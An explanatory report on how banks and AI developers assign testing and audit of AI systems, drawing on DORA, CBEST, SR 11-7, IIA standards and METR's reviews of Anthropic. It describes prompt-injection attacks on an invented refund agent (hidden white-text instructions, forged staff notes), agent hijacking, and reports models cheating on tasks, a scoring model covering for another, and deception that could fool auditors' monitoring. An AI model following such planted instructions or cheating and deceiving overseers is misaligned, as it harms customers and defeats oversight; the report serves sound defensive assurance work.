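Banks that the EU classes as significant, which the European Central Bank supervises, must use only external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority approves, verifies that the firm has enough resources, and ensures that conflicts of interest are avoided in designing and running the test. They must still hire external testers for every third test. A team that mixes staff and outsiders counts as internal, so adding a consultant does not meet this requirement. A firm tested only once every three years, the minimum frequency, could go nine years between fully external tests.

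An internal team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom must have worked for the firm, or for a technology supplier in the same group, for the previous 12 months. The European Commission does not explain the 12-month rule, but the rule stops a firm from hiring contractors for a single test and calling them internal. The firm must also disclose its use of internal testers in its reports to the authority.

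SR 11-7 allowed a bank to use its own validators indefinitely if their work was good. The EU's legislators allowed internal attackers only if an official approved and outsiders periodically took their place, and they barred the most important banks from using them at all. An AI laboratory could likewise let its own teams measure performance while regularly bringing in outsiders for attack testing of its most dangerous capabilities.

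### What past tests have found

Britain's counterpart is CBEST, which the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority run with the Financial Conduct Authority. Industry-accredited specialist companies attack the live systems of important banks, insurers and other financial firms. The regulators strongly encourage these firms to change testers between assessments and ask those that don't to explain why.

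The regulators also publish what the testers find. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments, in which testers often got through because of basic weaknesses. Firms had left systems unpatched and allowed weak passwords, staff kept passwords in spreadsheets, and some helpdesks barely checked who was calling. The regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment, but did not publish the number that failed, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

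In the same cycle, firms rated their own threat intelligence above target in every area. Those ratings did not cover passwords or helpdesks, so they don't contradict the testers' findings. But directors who saw only these ratings would have thought their firm was more secure than it was.

The previous year's results were similar. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024) "again" stressed basic security practices and singled out weak control over who can access what. The lessons are evidently slow to spread through the industry, but the repetition doesn't prove that tested firms failed to make repairs, because the participating firms may differ from year to year. The Bank recommends that risk managers and internal auditors oversee repairs, with evidence that each fix works and has reduced the firm's exposure.

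These publications are good evidence that realistic attacks find serious weaknesses even in large, closely supervised firms. They don't compare tested firms with untested ones, so they don't establish that tested firms suffer fewer real breaches. The evidence for model validation is even weaker. The American agencies say they drew on fifteen years of supervisory experience for SR 26-2, but the guidance contains no figures on whether validation reduced errors or losses.

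### How far the analogy with AI models holds

Replaying an attack is much less informative for a language model than in a penetration test, because the model's behaviour is probabilistic. In a penetration test, the attackers either reach a flag or don't, and the defenders can usually retrace their path through the logs. A language model may refuse a forged staff message many times and then follow a slightly different one. In the invented example, 3% of the variants of the forged note worked. If the bank replayed the attack with ten new variants, all ten would fail about 74% of the time (0.97^10), even if nobody had fixed anything.

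The validators' methods are more useful here. Under SR 11-7, they vary the inputs, use several kinds of test because each has weaknesses, and apply statistics to the results. Validators of a credit model can compare its forecasts with which borrowers later default, but for a customer-service agent, someone first has to define a wrong answer. The bank needs both validators and attackers, because validators study conditions that arise in the market, while attackers search for the one input that does the most harm.

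AI models also change too fast for the European timetable. The steps in the table add up to about 60 weeks if the bank takes the full time allowed for its documents and the attack lasts the minimum 12 weeks, not counting the authority's own deliberations. By then the supplier may have replaced the model. SR 11-7's rule that a material change triggers new validation suits AI better than a three-year cycle, provided the bank defines "material" sensibly. A new version of the model is clearly a material change, and a rewritten set of instructions or a new connection to customer accounts might be one too.

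The rule also works only if the bank knows about the change. Under DORA, a supplier that supports a critical or important function must report developments that could materially affect its ability to provide the service at the agreed level. An update that keeps the agent running but makes it easier to fool might not count, so the bank should explicitly ask for notice of model changes.

Finally, a buyer may have no right to attack the supplier's model. American supervisors never gave banks that right. In SR 11-7, they told banks to obtain test results and known limitations from the supplier and then validate their own use of the product, relying more on varied inputs and comparisons where they could not see inside it. The invented bank could likewise attack its agent through the chat window, but it would learn little about safeguards that run on the supplier's servers.

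DORA gives buyers more power. If a technology service supports a critical or important function, the contract must require the supplier to take part in the bank's threat-led tests and to give the bank rights of access, inspection and audit. The two sides may agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights. A bank that classifies customer service as neither critical nor important has to negotiate these terms itself.

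DORA also lets several financial firms test one supplier together. If individual tests could harm the supplier's other customers, the supplier may hire an external tester itself, under the direction of one of the participating firms. A group of banks could test a shared language model this way and spare its developer dozens of separate attacks. Each bank would still have to test its own agent, because the shared test would not cover the instructions the bank wrote or the customer accounts it connected.

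## Deciding which party tests which risk

If each team in a company chooses its own tests, several teams may test for the same weakness while nobody tests for another. Auditors guard against this with an assurance map, a table that lists each risk and the parties that provide assurance on it. The map shows who tests what today, and the company then has to decide who should do each test and how much of the budget to spend on it.

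Standard 9.5 of the IIA's rulebook requires the chief audit executive to coordinate with other assurance providers inside and outside the organisation, and suggests an assurance map as one way to do so. If she can't get enough coordination, she must tell senior managers and, if necessary, the board. Standard 9.4 also requires her to tell the board why her audit plan leaves out a high-risk area. Testing by another party is a good reason only if she can show who does it and how.

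Few organisations coordinate their assurance work well yet. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals by the information and software company Wolters Kluwer. Of their organisations, 60% had not begun to integrate their assurance work or were at an early stage, and only 9% had a mature arrangement.

### Drawing the map

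*Five steps to create an assurance map*, a short guide from the Chartered IIA, Britain's professional body for internal auditors, describes a method that requires only a spreadsheet. The auditor lists the main risks down the left side and every party that gives the board assurance across the top, from management to outsiders such as regulators. She fills in what each party does about each risk, then asks the parties to challenge the entries, ideally in one meeting. Once the executives are happy with the draft, she takes it to the chair of the board's audit committee, who may have a different view of which risks matter.

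For an AI system, the auditor should word each risk narrowly enough that someone can test it and an auditor can see whether anyone did, for example "A customer's email tricks the agent into paying a refund". Every team can truthfully claim to cover a risk as broad as "AI safety". The Chartered IIA suggests separate maps for complex risks such as cyber attacks, and an AI agent that can move money probably needs one too.

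Under the IIA's guidance, internal audit should rely on management's list of risks only if it has concluded that the company's risk management works, and it should check the key risks independently. Employees may also know of risks that aren't on the list. Schuett suggests that internal audit could be a contact point for whistleblowers, which would let an engineer report a danger that managers didn't want to list.

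Auditors can fill in the map by asking each team what it does, using what they already know, or starting from the teams' assessments of their own controls. The Chartered IIA warns that teams may answer inconsistently, and that relying on the auditors' own knowledge can take a long time. For AI testing, asking for the latest test report is safer than asking for a description of the work. The auditor can then record the date, the model version and the kinds of attack, so that readers can tell a test of last year's model from a test of the current one.

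Even an accurate entry can hide a gap. In *The Three Lines Intertwined*, Tarshish, Wallace and Ciancimino (2025) imagine an outside tester who checks a company's controls over financial reporting. The company properly restricts access to the database tables behind its accounts, but not to other tables in the same system. It still passes because only the accounting tables are in scope. An entry reading "database access: tested" would be true but would mislead the board. An entry in an AI map would mislead in the same way if testers had attacked the agent only through the chat window.

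Auditors and risk managers disagree about who should draw the assurance map. The IIA revised its Three Lines Model in July 2026. Mims (2026) writes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that internal audit may help to coordinate assurance because it sees the whole organisation and has access to the board. Protecht (2026), which sells risk-management software, argues in its blog post *The Three Lines in 2026* for the second line, which tends to work more closely with the first line on everyday controls. The post's author once built such a map from the second line, at an organisation that had outsourced its internal audit. Either arrangement can work, but a second-line team that draws the map is describing its own tests, so internal audit should at least check those entries.

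Two entries in the same row can be justified. The Chartered IIA expects more sources of assurance where the board will accept less risk. Paying two parties may be worthwhile if they try to steal refunds in different ways, but not if they both run the same public list of jailbreaks.

### Matching tests to testers

If nobody covers a risk, or the wrong party does, the company can use the following criteria to choose a tester.

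| The test... | Best placed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| needs rare attack skill or subject expertise | External testers | They may not know the system |
| judges a safeguard that colleagues designed | External testers | A hired firm depends on the company for its fee |
| needs access to secrets | In-house teams | They may share the builders' assumptions |
| must run again after every change | Second line | Fixed tests miss new attacks |
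| depends on knowing the organisation | Second line and internal audit | They may be too used to its habits to question them |

These criteria come from auditing standards and analogies with other industries, not from trials in which different parties ran the same test and researchers counted what each found.

Subject expertise matters most for dangers that few people can recognise. To find out whether a model really helps someone build a biological weapon, a tester has to know which steps are difficult and whether the model's answer would get anyone past them. Developers already hire specialists for such work. Gomez and colleagues name three: METR evaluates dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research looks for scheming and deception, and Irregular assesses how well models can carry out cyberattacks.

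Outsiders are also less likely to share the builders' assumptions. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red teaming, gives several reasons why in-house teams miss things. They may know too much about the system to approach it as a stranger would, they tend to look for the kinds of harm the developer has defined, and their members may be too alike. For example, a bank's own testers might check for rude replies because the bank's policy mentions them, but not check whether a customer would read a vague answer as a promise to pay.

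However, a firm the company pays is less independent than a researcher with no contract. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, treats in-house, contracted and independent evaluation as points on a scale. It says independent researchers have advantages the other groups lack, including wider expertise, freedom from conflicts of interest and a quick response to new problems. A company can list these researchers on its map if it has a way to receive their reports. But it can't ask them to test a particular risk by a particular date, so it still needs to assign that risk to someone else.

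Some tests need access that a company is reluctant to give outsiders. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses the models that developers use internally to write code, run experiments and train other models, often with a lot of autonomy. Ordinary outside reviewers struggle to assess the risks of these models because they would need direct access to the developer's systems and practices. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), it remains unclear how to balance useful access against the danger of misuse, theft or disclosure.

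A company can sometimes limit an outsider's access instead of refusing it. Gomez and colleagues report that OpenAI let Apollo Research read the private reasoning of two of its models, o3 and o4-mini, for a limited time and at a limited rate. They also describe "clean rooms", where an evaluator can't use an outside network or copy data, and the company logs all activity. In another case, METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether attackers could retrain an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to a dangerous level of capability. METR worked only from documents, so it could judge the method but not the model's behaviour.

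### Repeat tests, new attacks and audit samples

Frequently repeated robustness tests usually suit the second line. So do regression tests, which repeat an old test after a change to check whether anything has stopped working. Suppose the invented bank changes its agent's instructions every two weeks. Each time, someone has to send the agent the same few hundred messages and compare the replies with the previous ones. This work is mostly running a script, but an external firm would need a contract, access and time to learn the system before doing it. The second line already has the access and the earlier results.

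The agent's builders can also run these tests before they submit a change, but the second line should own the list of tests and set the pass mark, so that nobody under pressure to launch can drop a test that keeps failing. The tests should also include whole conversations. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends going beyond automated tests of single exchanges, because some behaviour appears only in sustained use.

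A model can pass all the old tests and still be easy to attack. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found this when it tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic has long since replaced, for agent hijacking. In this kind of attack, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The upgraded model resisted known attacks much better than the previous version did, so a bank that ran only regression tests would have recorded an improvement. But when the testers developed new attacks specifically for the upgraded model, their success rate rose sharply.

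Attackers who work on many different systems are more likely to invent new attacks than a bank's validators, who see only one system. An organisation can also reach such attackers through a public competition. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one that CAISI ran with the security company Gray Swan and other partners, in which participants competed to develop new attacks. The second line should add every successful attack to the regression tests, whoever found it, so that the external testers can spend their next visit on new ideas.

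Internal audit examines the testing programme as a whole, but it should also repeat a small sample of the tests, because otherwise it has to rely entirely on the testers' own account of the results.

Measurements such as automated benchmarks need outside checking as much as red teaming does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one provider that had promised to use specialised firms and academics as red teamers. The provider scored only 25% for letting third parties replicate its evaluations, because it had not promised that outsiders would run or audit its automated benchmarks.

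At the invented bank, an auditor might rerun 20 tests that the second line recorded as passes, using the same version of the agent. If five now fail, the records may be wrong, or the agent's behaviour may vary so much that one run per test is weak evidence, and she has to follow up either way. Repeating every test would use up the time she needs to examine the programme. The sample size she needs depends partly on the testers' competence and independence.

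### How quickly each kind of assurance goes out of date

Internal audit also has to divide its own time. Gomez and colleagues sort audits at an AI developer into three levels and rate each level by how soon changes make its conclusions unreliable, how much it costs, and how much it disrupts model releases.

| Level | What auditors examine | Speed of decay | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
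| Model | Dangerous capabilities, refusals and filters | High | High | High |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who may approve or stop a release, and what the board hears | Low | Low | Low |

Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but that evidence goes out of date fastest. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so the conclusions of a yearly audit would have to remain valid through three releases. A model-level audit also can't show whether someone could steal the weights.

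System-level audits cover the security of the weights and the other controls around the model. Auditors can use methods they know from IT and cybersecurity. Logging and access controls also change more slowly than models do. These audits can show whether the company would detect and contain a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

Governance changes least, but auditors who look only at governance may approve a company whose safeguards don't work. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had documented its risks and its procedures for handling incidents but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them in 2017.

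They therefore see value in combining the three levels, and they rate the combination as slow to decay because controls at one level can detect or make up for failures at another. This is only partly convincing. If a jailbreak test is six months old, even a good release committee can only notice its age and order a new one.

Gomez and colleagues treat a yearly audit as the professional baseline for most high-risk areas. It works best for governance and stable systems. For models and fast-changing systems, they suggest an audit every three or six months after a safety incident or an unexpected gain in capability. If a new kind of jailbreak appears between audits, auditors can do a narrower review in six to eight weeks, though it gives only limited assurance. Software can also check some controls continuously. More frequent audits take up more of the safety staff's time, because they have to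 answer the auditors' questions.

Internal audit should examine model-level work where the danger is greatest, as well as governance and systems, where its conclusions last longest. In the illustrative audit plan that Gomez and colleagues provide, two model-level audits get 100 days each, one on evaluations of cyber capabilities and one on safety filters, while incident response gets 80. The cyber evaluations come first because the remaining risk is highest there. The second line should keep the evidence up to date between audits.

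### In-house, co-sourced and outsourced audit

Few internal auditors have the skills for a model-level audit, so a company may want to bring outsiders into the audit itself. A red team hired for the second line works for management, so it doesn't fill this gap. Under co-sourcing, outside specialists work for internal audit, which stays in charge. Under outsourcing, an external firm supplies most or all of the auditors. Gomez and colleagues rate each arrangement by its risks, so a low rating is good.

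| Risk | In-house | Co-sourced | Outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little independence or credibility | Medium | Low | Low |
| Too little expertise | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Exposure of sensitive information | Low | Medium | High |
| Cost and inflexibility | Medium | Low | Medium |

In-house auditors know the company, can follow repairs over several years, and work within its security controls. But outsiders may feel that the company can't judge itself impartially. Auditors who come from its technical teams are also prone to self-review bias.

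An outsourced provider can start quickly and knows how other companies handle the same problems. It also looks more independent, although that is less reassuring if it also wants to sell consultancy or software to the developer. But it lacks an insider's context, and the developer has to share more secrets with it than under the other arrangements. A company can change its arrangement later. The British bank Monzo, for example, outsourced its whole audit function in 2018, later moved to co-sourcing, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

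Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who brings in specialists as needed. She can reserve the most sensitive material for her own team, or even for herself, and let the specialists work from validated answers. Their example is METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR based its assurance mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions and did not inspect the sensitive evidence behind those responses. This kept the evidence secure but left METR more dependent on what Anthropic told it. A chief audit executive should tell the board if she uses the same method.

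The main drawback of co-sourcing is the need for coordination. The internal and external auditors may do the same work twice, or each may assume the other is following up a finding. They also need secure ways to share evidence. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge all this, but none of the four risks they rate covers it, so their table makes co-sourcing look easier than it is. Before they start, the two sides should agree in writing who owns each finding and who checks the fix.

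The ratings are also judgments, which Gomez and colleagues based on professional standards, research on AI governance and practice in other industries. They did not measure how well audits worked at developers with different arrangements. They say the best form of sourcing needs more research and may be a hybrid that no other industry has yet established. Even so, co-sourcing is a sensible start for a company with few auditors who understand AI, because it keeps someone inside the company who answers to the board and lets the company change specialists as its risks change.

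### How the invented bank divides 120 days

Suppose the invented bank now lets its customer-service agent read customers' emails and issue refunds. It has 120 tester-days to divide between external testers, the second line and internal audit. All the figures are invented.

| Risk | External testers | Second line | Internal audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in emails | 35 | 10 | 3 | 48 |
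| Leaks of other customers' data | 20 | 10 | 3 | 33 |
| Unlawful advice | 5 | 10 | 1 | 16 |
| Unusual or misspelt input | 0 | 15 | 2 | 17 |
| Monitoring and shut-off | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | **60** | **45** | **15** | **120** |

A full assurance map would also have columns for the digital-banking team's own checks and for the supplier's tests of the underlying model. The table omits them because neither uses any of the 120 days.

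**Instructions hidden in emails** get 40% of the budget because anyone can email the bank and a successful attacker gets paid. An attacker might send an ordinary complaint with an instruction to refund £900 hidden in white text on a white background. The agent has to read the email to do its job and may follow the instruction. The external testers get 35 days because attackers keep finding new ways to disguise these instructions. The second line uses its 10 days to rerun known attacks whenever the agent changes. The auditors spend 3 days checking that the testers could reach the refund function and repeating a few of the attacks.

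**Leaks of other customers' data** also call for skilled attackers, who get 20 days. The attackers need help from people who know which records the agent can open, so the second line spends part of its 10 days on the agent's permissions and the rest on rerunning past leaks. The bank gives the testers fictitious accounts so that a successful test doesn't disclose a real customer's details. The auditors spend their 3 days checking that these accounts resembled real ones and repeating a sample of the tests. Some attacks fit two rows, such as a hidden instruction that makes the agent send out someone else's statement. The teams should agree beforehand who tests these, or each may leave them to the others.

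**Unlawful advice** is harder to recognise than to elicit. The agent might tell a customer that he can't dispute a payment when he legally can. The bank's compliance staff know the law and the bank's products, so the second line gets 10 of the 16 days. External testers get 5 days to see whether long, persistent conversations can push the agent into giving bad advice. The auditor needs only a day to compare a few of the compliance team's verdicts with the written rules.

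**Unusual or misspelt input** comes from honest customers rather than attackers. They misspell words, mix languages and paste in long chains of old emails. The bank has plenty of real examples, which the second line can turn into tests once it has removed the personal details. Someone has to repeat these tests after every change, and outsiders have no special advantage, so the second line gets 15 days and the external testers none. The auditors use their 2 days to rerun a sample and check whether anyone has deleted tests that kept failing.

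**Monitoring and shut-off** matter once an attack has succeeded. If the agent starts paying false refunds, an alarm should reach someone who can stop it. The auditors have 6 days to test this. They can send a burst of suspicious requests to a test copy of the agent and time how long a person takes to respond. They can also ask the employee on night duty to switch the agent off, to see whether she knows how and has the authority.

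Internal audit spends more days on this row than on any other, yet the row contains the largest gap on the map. For the other risks, the auditors check work that somebody else has done. Only internal audit tests the shut-off, so the auditors have to do the basic testing themselves, and nobody reviews it. Such a gap can arise without carelessness, because each of the other teams could reasonably suppose that another had tested the shut-off. The external testers have a contract to attack the agent, the second line tests the agent's replies, and the digital-banking team that built the shut-off assumes that it works.

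If the auditors test the switch after every change and managers come to treat the test as their own safeguard, internal audit would be doing the second line's job and could not independently judge whether it was done well. The IIA's *Statements of Position* reaffirmed in July 2026 that a chief audit executive who takes on second-line responsibilities needs safeguards for her function's independence. It would be simpler for her to keep the 6 days in this plan, report the gap to the board, and ask management to assign regular shut-off tests to the second line in the next plan.

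The second line could do much of this with little extra work. The external testers already send the agent many hostile emails. If the bank keeps its alarms switched on during those attacks, the second line can record which attacks the monitoring staff noticed and how long they took to stop the refunds. The auditors could then check that record and repeat one shut-off themselves.

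## Choosing testers and deciding how far to rely on their work

In the hypothetical bank's plan, external testers and the second line do 105 of the 120 days of testing, so most of what the chief audit executive tells the board will depend on work her own staff did not do. She has to judge the testers before the bank chooses them, and judge their work when the report arrives.

Before the bank hires a firm, the internal auditor asks whether it could produce work she can use. At that point, the bank can still require the testers by contract to log every attempt, disclose any other business they have with the bank, and send their report to internal audit and management at the same time. If she first hears about the test when the report arrives, the testers may already have deleted their logs. Once she has the report, she asks whether the work supports the conclusions, because even a good firm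 can send inexperienced staff, run out of time or claim more than it found.

Under Standard 9.5, the chief audit executive must consider relying on other providers' work. If she relies on it, the IIA requires her to document the basis for doing so. She is still responsible for internal audit's conclusions, so if she tells the board that the agent's controls are good and it leaks customer data a month later, she can't blame the red team whose report she used.

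Internal auditors can save a lot of audit time by relying on other teams' work. IIA-Australia's *Factsheet* suggests that where the first or second line already provides effective assurance, internal auditors may confirm that it works instead of auditing the activity themselves. If they expect to rely on the same team for years, they and the team should agree in writing what assurance the team will provide and what testing and evidence will support it. The chief audit executive should reconsider the arrangement periodically, because the team may lose its best people.

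### Five checks on a tester

The IIA lists five things to consider about another provider, and they apply to a hired firm and to a second-line team alike.

The auditor should first check for conflicts of interest by asking any external firm for a written list of its financial ties to the company, including investments, other contracts and research funding. Late disclosure is a warning sign even if the work is sound. The research group Epoch AI revealed only in December 2024 that OpenAI had supported the creation of Epoch's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and some people in the field alleged impropriety, according to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). In a second-line team, a conflict is more likely to come from how the team is paid. The auditor should ask how managers set the team's bonuses, and worry if any bonus depends on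 the launch date.

Reporting lines show who could put pressure on the tester. With a hired firm, she asks who signed the contract and who can request changes to the draft, and she gets both the first draft and the final report. If a weakness went from "critical" to "moderate" between the two, the testers should be able to explain why. With a second-line team, she asks who sets its leader's pay and requests an example of a launch the team opposed. A team that has never opposed a launch may have tested only good products, but she should check whether it could have objected.

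Competence depends on the people who will do the work, so she asks for their names and experience and for a redacted report from a similar job. A firm that has only tested websites may not know how to hide instructions in an email that an AI agent will read. Second-line validators who have spent years on credit models may know the statistics but may never have written an attack. It is a good sign when testers admit what they don't know. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR said that it lacked the expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity to investigate one of Anthropic's claims in depth. An auditor would need somebody else to investigate that claim.

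She can check skill more directly by planting a known weakness for the testers to find. But she may not have many testers to choose from. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers. A bank may have to accept a less experienced firm and check its work more closely.

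To judge the testers' method and care, the auditor asks for the test plan, the complete log and evidence that a second person reviewed the results. If a report contains only the best attacks, she can't tell how hard the testers tried. If a second-line team ran the tests, she also compares the pass mark in the plan with the one in the report, in case the team lowered it after seeing the results.

Finally, she traces each main conclusion in the summary back to the logs. Testers who attacked the agent only through the chat window can't conclude that it protects customer data if it also reads emails. They might have noticed this problem themselves if they had had the right to widen the scope. A second-line team makes a similar mistake if it reports that all tests passed without mentioning the ones it dropped.

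### Full, partial or no reliance

The IIA's *Global Practice Guide* (2025) describes an approach to assessing how far an auditor can rely on others' work. With full reliance, the auditor makes the five checks and then uses the result without repeating any tests. With partial reliance, she uses only some of the conclusions, repeats a sample of the tests or adds her own. If she can't rely on the work at all, the IIA says she can either retest it and gather more information or do the assurance work independently. Few internal auditors can attack a model, so in practice she may have to hire someone else or tell the board that she can't give a conclusion.

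An auditor should decide how far to rely on a tester separately for each conclusion. Suppose a firm with a poor method shows that a forged staff note makes a bank's AI agent disclose an address. The auditor can replay the note and see the address herself, so the firm's poor method hardly matters. But if the same firm says it found no other leaks, the value of that statement depends entirely on how well it looked. An auditor therefore needs to know much more about a tester to rely on a clean result than to rely on a weakness it found.

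### Repeating a sample of tests

Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, the auditor needs these records from the tester to repeat a test fairly:

- the saved prompts, including the agent's own instructions and any documents or earlier messages it had read
- the exact model version
- the settings, such as the tools the agent could use and its temperature, which controls how much chance enters each reply
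- the scoring rules that separate a pass from a failure
- the number of times the tester ran each prompt

Test results can depend on the infrastructure used and on how testers look for cheating. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) records 5 runs in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on METR's tasks and 19 in which its successor, Opus 4.6, did. METR warned that it had used different infrastructure for the two models and had not looked for cheating in the same way. The counts alone therefore don't show how much worse the newer model was.

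The auditor should draw the sample herself, at random from the full log, because testers might offer their neatest cases. Suppose 12 of the 400 attempts with the forged note at the invented bank succeeded, and she reruns 100 of the 400. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, she should expect about three successes, and she would get between one and six about 92% of the time. If she gets 15, she and the testers almost certainly ran different tests, and she should compare versions, settings and scoring rules.

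When a result changes on a rerun, the auditor needs to repeat that test several times. In the earlier invented example, where five of 20 recorded passes failed when rerun, she could run each of the five another ten times. A prompt that fails three times in ten will pass a single test about 70% of the time, so the original record may be accurate but based on too few runs. If a prompt fails all ten times, she should suspect a wrong record or a change in the agent.

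If the supplier has withdrawn the tested version, a reviewer can't rerun the tests. She can still check the testers' verdicts by rescoring the saved conversations, but she won't learn how the new version behaves.

### When another AI model scores the results

Testers often produce more conversations than people can read, so they use another AI model to score the conversations. The auditor is then relying on the scoring model as well as on the testers. In some of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, for example, the scorer was mostly Opus 4.5, and two models from the same developer may miss the same problems. In its March 2026 review, METR recommended using several different models for important reviews, ideally with people verifying their judgements. An important problem is then less likely to go unnoticed because one model missed it or covered for another.

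Automated checks can also leave gaps. Anthropic used AI to scan its training environments for anything that rewarded a model for seeking power, but the scan failed to run on 4% of them. Staff did a basic review of those by hand. An auditor should always ask how many cases an automated check missed because it failed to run.

To check a scorer, at least two people should read a sample of the conversations it marked safe and of those it marked as failures, without seeing its verdicts. Suppose a model scores 1,000 test conversations at the invented bank and marks 30 as leaks. The readers agree with 27 of the 30. They also read 200 of the 970 conversations marked safe and find four leaks, or 2%, which suggests about 19 among all 970.

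The scorer would then agree with people on about 98% of conversations but miss about two leaks in five. The agreement rate looks good only because leaks are rare. The estimate of 19 missed leaks is rough because the readers found only four, and the true number could plausibly be between about 5 and 50. The auditor should have people read more of the "safe" conversations before she reports a leak rate to the board. The testers should repeat the check whenever they change the scoring model or its instructions.

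### Who hires, who pays and who can publish

An outside firm can depend on a company as much as an employee does, so the auditor has to look at the terms of each engagement. If the digital-banking team picks the testers and can drop them next year, the testers have a reason to go easy on the team. It would be safer for internal audit or the board's audit committee to approve the choice of testers and any early dismissal.

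An outside review may not happen if nobody is required to order it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from management and helps choose the company's board, could have requested an external review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so.

A fee that depends on the result is an obvious conflict of interest, but the hope of repeat business can also influence a tester, and it is harder to see. The auditor should therefore ask what share of the tester's income comes from the company. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, though companies give it access to models and free use of them. It is funded by donations and, according to its fundraising page, *METR*, cannot accept any made by employees of frontier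 AI companies or at their direction. But METR still needs the companies' cooperation, and a company that disliked one review could refuse the next.

A firm that also sells filters or monitoring tools may have an incentive to overstate the weaknesses it finds, because each one is a reason to buy its products. The auditor should have someone with no product to sell check the firm's severity ratings.

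Confidentiality terms determine who learns of unfavourable findings. METR said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude in its early pilots, partly because it had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies. A company has good reason to remove secrets from a report before publication. A right to veto the whole report is much worse, because readers then see only the reports the company allows. For the bank's auditor, the most important term is one that lets the testers send their unedited report to her and the board.

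When the company under audit pays the auditor, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. It also calls for urgent exploration of other ways to pay auditors. Its requirements become stricter as an audit offers more assurance, from ordinary conflict disclosures for a limited audit to payment by someone other than the company for a high-assurance audit.

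### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit of a frontier developer.

| Level | Typical work | What a reader may conclude | What could still be wrong | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months of tests through an API, with some internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Practice may differ from the documents, and skilled testers might draw out more dangerous behaviour | $300,000–600,000 |
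| 2. Moderate | Months of tests with safeguards removed, plus logs and staff interviews | The company's own evaluations hold up in the sample that auditors repeated | Problems in systems outside the sample, hidden training runs, skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years, with access to the inside of every model and authority to examine anything | The conclusion is highly likely to be true | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring tools | Several million dollars a year |
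| 4. Very high | Continuous checks of hardware and records, with surprise inspections | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody foresaw | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level was achievable immediately and the second would be feasible by the middle of the year. They recommended the first as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The two highest levels were not yet feasible. At the first two levels, the company may still pay its auditor, and auditors can catch carelessness but will probably miss deliberate deception. Many contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, which would gain from more auditing.

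The levels are still useful to a buyer. If the invented bank's supplier sends it an external assessment, the bank's auditor can ask how long the assessors worked, what they could see and what they repeated. She can conclude from a three-week test through the API that the assessors found no glaring problem in the system they tested, but she learns almost nothing about the agent the bank has built on top of it.

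### What outsiders don't know and what they might leak

Some people object that external testers don't understand the company and may expose its secrets. METR's March 2026 review supports the first objection, because METR dropped several criticisms after Anthropic privately explained things that Anthropic's report had left out. For example, METR had wanted evidence on whether the model reasons openly about cheating, and withdrew the point when Anthropic said that the model generally does. External testers can learn much of what they're missing by asking the company, but they then rely more on its answers.

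Deeper access also exposes valuable secrets to leaks and theft, and an auditor who serves several AI companies could carry information between them, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both sides' secrets during an evaluation, but only on small models that were not in production.

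A company can also ask how a tester handles secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

### METR's 2025 review of Anthropic

METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report shows how to decide which conclusions a review supports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and METR's review.

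METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes its evidence in detail. Over about ten weeks, METR staff read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to determine that Claude Opus 4 was below its threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR also had its own earlier measurements of the length of tasks the models could complete.

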